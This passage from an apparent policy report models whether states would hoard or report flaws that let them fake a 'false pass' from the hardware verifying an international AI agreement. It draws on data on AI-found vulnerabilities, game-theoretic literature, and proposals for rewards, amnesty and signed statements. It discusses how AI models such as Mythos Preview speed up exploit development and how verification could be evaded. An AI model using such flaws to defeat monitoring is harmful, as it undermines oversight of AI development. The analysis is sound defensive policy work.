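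The Zero Day Clock exaggerates the change. Its data stop on 1 July 2026, which gave attackers about eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018 but at most 18 months to exploit one from 2025. The data for newer flaws therefore omit slow cases, such as a delay of 771 days. VulnCheck's sample seems to include older flaws that attackers first used in 2026, which would raise its median. Both sources nevertheless indicate that attacks are starting sooner. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 23 per cent of the flaws in its sample on or before the day of disclosure. *Certifying Ghosts* cautions that the Zero Day Clock's data do not prove that AI caused the change.

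All these figures except the first cover only flaws that attackers used, which leaves out most flaws. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for all flaws disclosed in that period, according to CyberScoop (2026).

Even a careful disclosure can help an attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that announcements of flaws used to include too little detail for attackers to work out how to exploit them, so many attacks began only after researchers published a working example. But when Microsoft announced a patch for its file-sharing tool SharePoint in 2025, Chinese state attackers began exploiting a similar, unpatched flaw within days.

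AI makes it riskier to announce a flaw while withholding the method. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview can often develop a powerful exploit with minimal information about a flaw. A party that wanted to cheat would know where to direct its own AI models as soon as the technical body gave its first notice. Years before such models existed, the research group in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of only 22 days to turn a flaw it had found into a working exploit. The parties should therefore rely on pausing the chips and sending inspectors, and treat the secrecy of the method as extra protection.

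### Whether disclosure speeds repair

Supporters of disclosure expect it to pressure manufacturers. Google Project Zero saw repairs speed up after it introduced deadlines, but it had no comparison group, and some companies might have become faster anyway.

Pressure also cannot make up for a lack of staff. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 530 flaws it rated high or critical to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75. These repairs took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In September Garrity counted 2,096 findings of all kinds that Anthropic had reported but nobody had confirmed as repaired. Poor sorting may explain some of this backlog. Of the flaws that both the AI and the maintainers had rated, the AI called 91.5 per cent high or critical, but the maintainers agreed that only 51.3 per cent were.

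Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. Anthropic reports that its business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they did not have to wait for volunteers. The parties to an AI agreement could therefore pay engineers to maintain the shared software from the start.

### Applying the figures to verification hardware

The software figures apply best to a verification system's software, such as its cryptographic libraries, B's checking program and the code in monitoring devices. If the parties let one another inspect this code, as Baker and colleagues suggest for monitoring devices, each can use AI to search it for flaws. One that widely available models can find will probably not stay secret for long.

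A flaw in a chip's circuits could last much longer than one in software. The researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers had changed the code, and less often because of rediscovery, but nobody can rewrite a circuit after manufacture. The nearest parallel in the study is a group of 13 flaws, about 6 per cent of the total, in products whose makers no longer issued updates. Ablon and Bogart called these flaws "immortal" and left them out of the survival analysis, so the average of 6.9 years may be too short for circuits. A later RAND analysis found that flaws in IT infrastructure lasted about three years on average, longer than those in other kinds of software, but neither study measured flaws in AI chips.

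AI chips are expensive, so fewer outsiders test them than test Chrome, which anyone can download. This should also make public rediscovery slower. But outsiders do find flaws in protected hardware, as TEE.fail shows. Herr and colleagues' data include a flaw in the protected area of Qualcomm's phone chips that an outside researcher and Qualcomm's staff found separately. This flaw is more like an attestation flaw than a browser flaw is, but one example is weak evidence of how often such rediscovery happens.

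Rival governments might also matter more than public testers, because they would have large budgets and strong reasons to study the same few devices. If B's engineers can find 70 per cent of the flaws in a device, and their successes are unrelated to A's, there is a 70 per cent chance that B can find a given flaw that A is keeping secret. The chance is higher if both teams tend to find the easier flaws. B's chance could be this high even if no member of the public ever found a flaw.

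The parties could measure this overlap by planting flaws in test devices. If A and B each report 14 of the 20 planted flaws and have 12 in common, B has found 12 of A's 14, or 86 per cent. A could use that figure to estimate the chance that B also knows about a genuine flaw that A has found, if the planted flaws are as hard to find as genuine ones and both sides report everything they find. This estimate would be more useful than any rate from browsers or phones.

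The figures on attacks are harder to apply to verification. Criminals can choose among tens of thousands of flaws and ignore nearly all of them, but a state that wants to hide a training run needs only one false pass and already controls the machines. The low rate of 1.3 per cent is therefore not reassuring here. But disclosing a false pass would add few potential attackers, because only a few states have large data centres covered by the agreement. Those states can also pause the affected chips until a patch is ready, whereas a hospital usually cannot switch off its computers.

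Measurements in whole days are also too coarse for a software flaw that engineers can repair quickly. A forbidden run can take little more than a day, so the parties would need to know whether a rival could exploit the flaw before inspectors arrived. For a flaw that only new chips can fix, the exact speed hardly matters, because even a rival that needed six months to exploit it would be ready long before the replacement chips were.

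## When reporting pays better than hoarding

A finder who knew how soon a rival would discover the same flaw could estimate what keeping it secret is worth and compare that with the value of reporting it. A simple model shows this comparison and how a reward, an amnesty or better detection could change the finder's choice.

### The value of a secret flaw

Suppose state A has found a false pass. Keeping it secret for later use is worth *v* a year to A. State B finds the same flaw at a yearly rate *r*, and A then loses *L* because B can cheat. Someone exposes the hoarding at a yearly rate *d*, and A then suffers a penalty *P*. Either event ends the hoarding. A also values later gains slightly less, at a yearly discount rate *ρ*.

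In an average year of hoarding, A gains *v* and expects to lose *rL* to rediscovery and *dP* to exposure. It collects the difference only while the secret lasts. An income of 1 a year that stops at a rate of *r* + *d*, and that A discounts at *ρ*, is worth 1/(*ρ* + *r* + *d*) in total. The value of hoarding is therefore:

(*v* − *rL* − *dP*) / (*ρ* + *r* + *d*)

Reporting brings a reward *R* and a loss *C*, such as from pausing the chips. Reporting is better for A when *R* − *C* is greater than the value of hoarding.

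Suppose *v* = 10, *L* = 60, *P* = 50, *d* = 0.02 and *ρ* = 0.05, and the reward exactly covers the cost of reporting, so that reporting is worth zero. These payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured what a false pass would be worth to a government, so the example can show whether each change favors reporting or hoarding but not what a real state would do.

A breaks even on hoarding when *r* is 0.15. If *r* is 0.057, about the share of flaws in Ablon and Bogart's stockpile that became public each year, A gains 5.58 in an average year and hoarding is worth about 44. If *r* is 0.20, slightly below the share of Android flaws that a second person reported within a year, A loses 3 in an average year and hoarding is worth about −11. Ablon and Bogart's other estimate, an average life of 6.9 years, implies a rate of 0.145, at which A would be nearly indifferent between hoarding and reporting.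 The uncertainty in that study is large enough to change A's decision.

Those rates also include discoveries by the public, which hurt A less than discoveries by B. If a researcher or the technical body finds the flaw and reports it, A loses its secret but B never gets to exploit it. Such discoveries increase the denominator of the fraction without changing the numerator. At a rate of 0.5 a year, they would reduce the value of hoarding from 44 to about 9, but no amount of honest testing could make it negative. Honest testing would still reduce the reward needed to make reporting pay better than hoarding, since a net reward of 10 would be enough at that rate.

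The parties should therefore want honest people to do as much of the searching as possible. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) models hackers who choose which systems to examine. Those who would exploit a flaw generally gain more from finding one than those who would report it, so they are more willing to put extra effort into examining a closed system. By this reasoning, secret chip designs would discourage honest testers more than they would discourage B's intelligence service.

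Another way to help honest testers is to give them better tools before others get them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models an AI company deciding when to release a model that both attackers and defenders could use. Defenders benefited when they got it early, but not when both sides got it at once, because attackers have fewer steps to complete. The capability figures came from a panel of language models standing in for experts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. AI companies could let the technical body test the verification technology with each new model before release, although a government with influence over the company might still get access to the model first.

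### Rewards, amnesty and detection

The table shows how several changes to the example would affect A's choice.

| Change to the example | Value of hoarding at *r* = 0.057 | Value of hoarding at *r* = 0.20 | A reports if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | −11 | 0.15 |
| The reward exceeds the cost of reporting by 20 | 44 | −11 | 0.095 |
| The detection rate rises from 0.02 to 0.10 | 8 | −20 | 0.083 |
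| The penalty rises from 50 to 250 | 12 | −26 | 0.083 |
| Reporting late costs A an extra 30, with no amnesty | 44 | −11 | 0.37 |
| There is a 20 per cent chance that B already has the flaw | 23 | −21 | 0.106 |
| Only A can exploit the flaw | 71 | 33 | No rate is high enough |

A reward raises A's gain from reporting without changing the value of hoarding. The reward has to be large when rediscovery is slow. At a rediscovery rate of 0.057, A would need a net reward of more than 44, over four times what the secret is worth in a year.

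Making detection five times as likely lowers the break-even rate by the same amount as making the penalty five times as large, because either change raises the expected penalty from 1 to 5 a year. More frequent detection also ends the hoarding sooner, which reduces A's gain when hoarding is profitable and its loss when it is not. At *r* = 0.057, A would report without any net reward if the detection rate reached about 0.13. If each person who knows the secret has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it each year, about 13 people would have to know it to reach that rate.

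An amnesty matters most to a state that is already hoarding. Suppose A began hoarding when the rediscovery rate was 0.057, and AI has since raised it to 0.20. A now expects to lose 11 by keeping the secret. But if the penalty for reporting late is 30, A still loses less by staying silent. An amnesty that removed this penalty would lead A to report.

However, an amnesty that A can count on in advance encourages hoarding, much as it encourages cheating. Say A expects the rate to rise from 0.057 to 0.20 after two years on average. Without an amnesty, the early gains from hoarding and the later losses roughly cancel, so hoarding is worth about zero at the start. With one, A can keep the flaw secret while the rate is low and confess when it rises, so hoarding is worth about 9. Limiting the amnesty to flaws that states knew about before the agreement began would largely avoid this problem, because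 most of those states would have decided whether to hoard before anyone proposed the amnesty.

### When the rival has the flaw or cannot use it

A cannot be sure it found the flaw first. If B already has it, A suffers the loss of 60 at once. At *r* = 0.057, hoarding is not worthwhile if A thinks the chance that B already has the flaw is more than 42 per cent. If B's engineers had already found 70 per cent of the flaws in a device, and A had no reason to think this one was unusually hard to find, hoarding it would be worth about −29.

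A and B might be able to check whether they know of the same flaw without revealing their other secrets. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kühn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a privacy-preserving system through which states could reduce their stockpiles of exploits. Cryptographic methods can compare two secret lists and reveal only the shared entries. If A and B found a match, each would know that its rival could cheat in the same way, and both would have reason to report the flaw. But a state could submit an empty list, or fill its list with guesses to learn what the other had. Taking part would also amount to admitting that a state hoards flaws, so the parties would need to promise not to punish anyone for a match.

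If only A can exploit the flaw, for example because it affects a chip that A uses and B does not, *L* falls to zero and the threat of rediscovery does much less to deter hoarding. Hoarding would be worth 71 at the lower rediscovery rate and would stay profitable however fast B searched. To get A to report, the parties would need a very large reward or a detection rate above 0.20. If A instead found a leak in its own data centre that only B could exploit, the secret would be worth nothing to A and hoarding would be worth about −35, so A would report the leak immediately.

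### When both states are choosing

B also has to decide what to do with the flaws it finds. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this decision for ordinary software as a game between two states that depend on the same programs. A state that finds a flaw can stockpile it or tell the manufacturer, which repairs it for everybody at once. It cannot repair only its own computers while keeping the flaw for attacks. The other state may later find the same flaw and face the same choice, and neither knows whether it found the flaw first.

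If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both hold it, these effects cancel. Until someone reports the flaw, each state also suffers a harm *δ*, between 0 and 1, from criminals and other outsiders.

Moore and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, pairs of choices where neither state can do better by changing only its own. They found that both states reporting is an equilibrium only if *δ* is 1, its highest possible value. If B always reports, A knows that any unreported flaw it finds is new to B. A can safely stockpile the flaw, since at worst B will find it later and have it repaired. When *δ* is below 1, the best equilibrium has one state reporting while the other stockpiles, and the less skilled state tends to be the one reporting. Its reports may achieve little, because it finds fewer flaws.

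Likelier rediscovery also favours disclosure in this game. For two equally skilled states, the payoffs imply that both can settle into stockpiling if the harm *δ* is no more than (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is now the probability that the second state ever finds the flaw. The states will tolerate a harm of up to 0.82 if *r* is 0.1, close to the figure for Windows that Moore and colleagues thought realistic, but only 0.33 if *r* is 0.5.

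In a second version of the game, states can attack, and one may be more willing to attack than the other. The more reluctant state may choose to report the flaws it finds, even if it is twice as skilled as its rival, while the rival attacks. Moore and colleagues suggested that a ban on cyberattacks could produce this result if the United States obeyed it and Russia did not. An AI agreement could likewise lead the more honest party to report flaws while the other exploits them.

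The game includes no reward for reporting and no penalty for hoarding. An AI agreement could add either, which makes these results less discouraging. If the parties gave a net reward *w* to any state that reported a flaw, both states reporting would become an equilibrium once *w* reached (1 − *r*)(1 − *δ*). With *r* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.3, that is 0.56, or just over half of what a state gains by being the only one with the flaw. An expected penalty of the same size for hoarding would have the same effect.

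Later models give states more options. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) lets them act repeatedly, copy attacks used against them, and work out new attacks from published repairs. In one example, both states did best by reporting the flaw and never attacking. One of them had little to gain from attacking, and its rival had a 90 per cent chance of copying any attack and could do ten times as much damage with it. When neither state could copy attacks, both attacked as soon as they could. When copying was still possible but one state made repairs more slowly, the other attacked.

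An AI agreement could partly meet both conditions. A state that sends forged certificates gives its rival samples to study, and pausing the affected chips protects everyone much faster than repairing them. This protection would weaken if the parties had to restart faulty chips before replacements arrived. Bao and colleagues also found that states behaved more aggressively in shorter games, so a state that expected the agreement to collapse soon might exploit a flaw it would otherwise report.

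In Chen, Han and colleagues' *Disclose or Exploit?* (2020), a state chooses how long to exploit a flaw before disclosing it. The first to disclose gains a good reputation and protects its own companies, so a state can profit from the flaw and then take credit for reporting it. To prevent this, the parties should pay a reward only if the finder can account for what it did with the flaw before reporting it.

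### Why silence reveals little

B might hope to learn something when A reports no flaws, since silence is very informative in some markets. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Sellers who understand this reveal the true number.

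Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. If buyers can detect any withholding, they respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that a missing fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

The reasoning fails when others cannot tell whether the silent party knows anything. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies why company managers withhold information that would affect the share price. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) explains that a manager with good news announces it, while one with bad news keeps quiet and looks the same as one who has no news.

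From the outside, a state that hoards a flaw looks like one that has found none. Suppose state B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that state A found a flaw this year, and a 50 per cent chance that A would hoard any flaw it found. Before B knows whether A will report a flaw, it puts the probability that A is hoarding one at 15 per cent. If A reports nothing, that probability rises only to about 18 per cent. But if B thought A had a 95 per cent chance of finding a flaw, it would rise from about 48 to 90 per cent. B can therefore infer more from A's silence when it has evidence that A searches hard and well, such as A's record of finding planted flaws.

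It may also make A less inclined to stay silent. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors sometimes learn whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the less the company withholds.

Flaws also differ from apples because a state that has found none cannot prove it. A seller with a full box can let buyers count the apples, which sets that seller apart from those with less to show. A state can prove only that it has found a flaw, by demonstrating it, so B cannot reasonably treat a lack of proof as an admission that the state is hiding one.

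Which flaws a state withholds may depend on its motives. Hummel and colleagues predict that managers who care only about the share price will reveal moderately bad news and hide the worst, while managers whose interests are closer to the investors' will do the reverse. By analogy, a state that mainly wants to look honest might report minor flaws and hoard one that produces a false pass, whereas a state that wants verification to work might report the false-pass flaw and not bother with the minor ones. B should therefore give more weight to the severity of the flaws A reports than to their number.

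### Regular statements of "no known flaw"

The parties could make silence more informative by requiring a signed statement every three months. The heads of each party's intelligence service, military cyber unit and verification laboratories would declare that, after asking their staff, they knew of no unreported flaw in the shared verification technology. A state that hoarded a flaw would then need at least one of these officials to sign a false statement.

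A state that hoards flaws may well be willing to lie, so a signed statement is informative only if some officials would refuse to sign a false one. Suppose honest states always sign, and a hoarding state fails to produce a statement one time in five because an official refuses. If B initially sees a 15 per cent chance that the other state is hoarding, one signed statement lowers that to about 12 per cent, and four lower it to about 7 per cent. This assumes that the chance of refusal is independent each time. If the same officials sign every time, B learns almost nothing from the later statements, since a person who has lied once will probably lie again.

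A missing statement would be stronger evidence. It would raise B's suspicion from 15 to about 64 per cent, even if honest states missed one deadline in 50 through disorganisation.

The statements might do more good inside A's government. If preparing them let eight more people in on the secret, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of revealing it, the detection rate in the payoff model would rise from 0.02 to 0.10, and the value of hoarding at *r* = 0.057 would fall from 44 to 8. A would obviously be tempted to keep the signers ignorant so that they could sign honestly. The statement should therefore name the units that each signer asked and include a signed answer from the head of each unit. A could still leave a secret unit off the list, but the person who omitted it would know the reason.

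The wording would have to allow for the short delays that protect intelligence sources. If A could not sign because it had found a flaw last week and was watching for signs that B was exploiting it, the missing statement would warn B. To avoid this, the statement could cover only flaws the party had known about for more than 30 days.

### Where the model fails

Parts of a government can have different interests in a flaw. Friedman, Moore and Procaccia, in *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, point to a potential conflict of interest when the same organisation has to break into foreign systems and protect its own country's. In the payoff model, an intelligence service might receive the whole benefit of a secret flaw but bear only a quarter of the losses, while the rest fall on the companies that own the data centres and the diplomats who have to explain the breach. At *r* = 0.20, the flaw would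 be worth 25 to the service but −11 to the country, so the service would have good reason to hide it from its own president. A reward paid to the national treasury would not change that, but credit or funding for the team that found the flaw might.

Leaders may also value the agreement for its own sake, which seems likely to make them more honest but can also lead them to hide flaws. Suppose A's president would lose 300 if the agreement collapsed, and exposure of a hoarded flaw would have an even chance of causing this. The expected penalty for exposure then rises from 50 to 200, and at *r* = 0.20 hoarding is worth −22. But if reporting the flaw also had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the agreement, reporting would be worth −30, and the president would keep quiet to protect the agreement. The president might decide differently after considering that B's cheating could destroy it too. The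 parties can make a report less likely to destroy the agreement by planning how to carry on without a faulty chip, so that a report leads to a temporary change of methods and does not call the whole agreement into question.

A state could also report a flaw that does not exist. If A has 10,000 chips and B has 40,000 of the same kind, a false report that pauses all of them for half a day costs A about $100,000 in lost chip value and B about $410,000. Neither sum matters to a government, but a pause at the right moment could delay an important project, and repeated false reports could exhaust the technical body's staff. Commercial platforms also receive worthless reports, and *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models how obstacles meant to discourage spam affect the profits of the companies that use them. The technical body could ask for a deposit and return it once its engineers had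 reproduced the flaw. A state could easily afford a large deposit, but it would drive away independent researchers, who should be able to submit a working demonstration instead.

True reports can be harder to deal with. A might find a flaw in a chip that only B uses, say nothing for a year, and report it a week before B is due to finish a major project. The technical body would confirm the flaw and B would have to stop work. In the payoff model, hoarding and reporting are alternatives, but here A hoards the flaw to report it at the worst time for B. A duty to report flaws within days of finding them would make the delay a breach, if B could show when A found the flaw.
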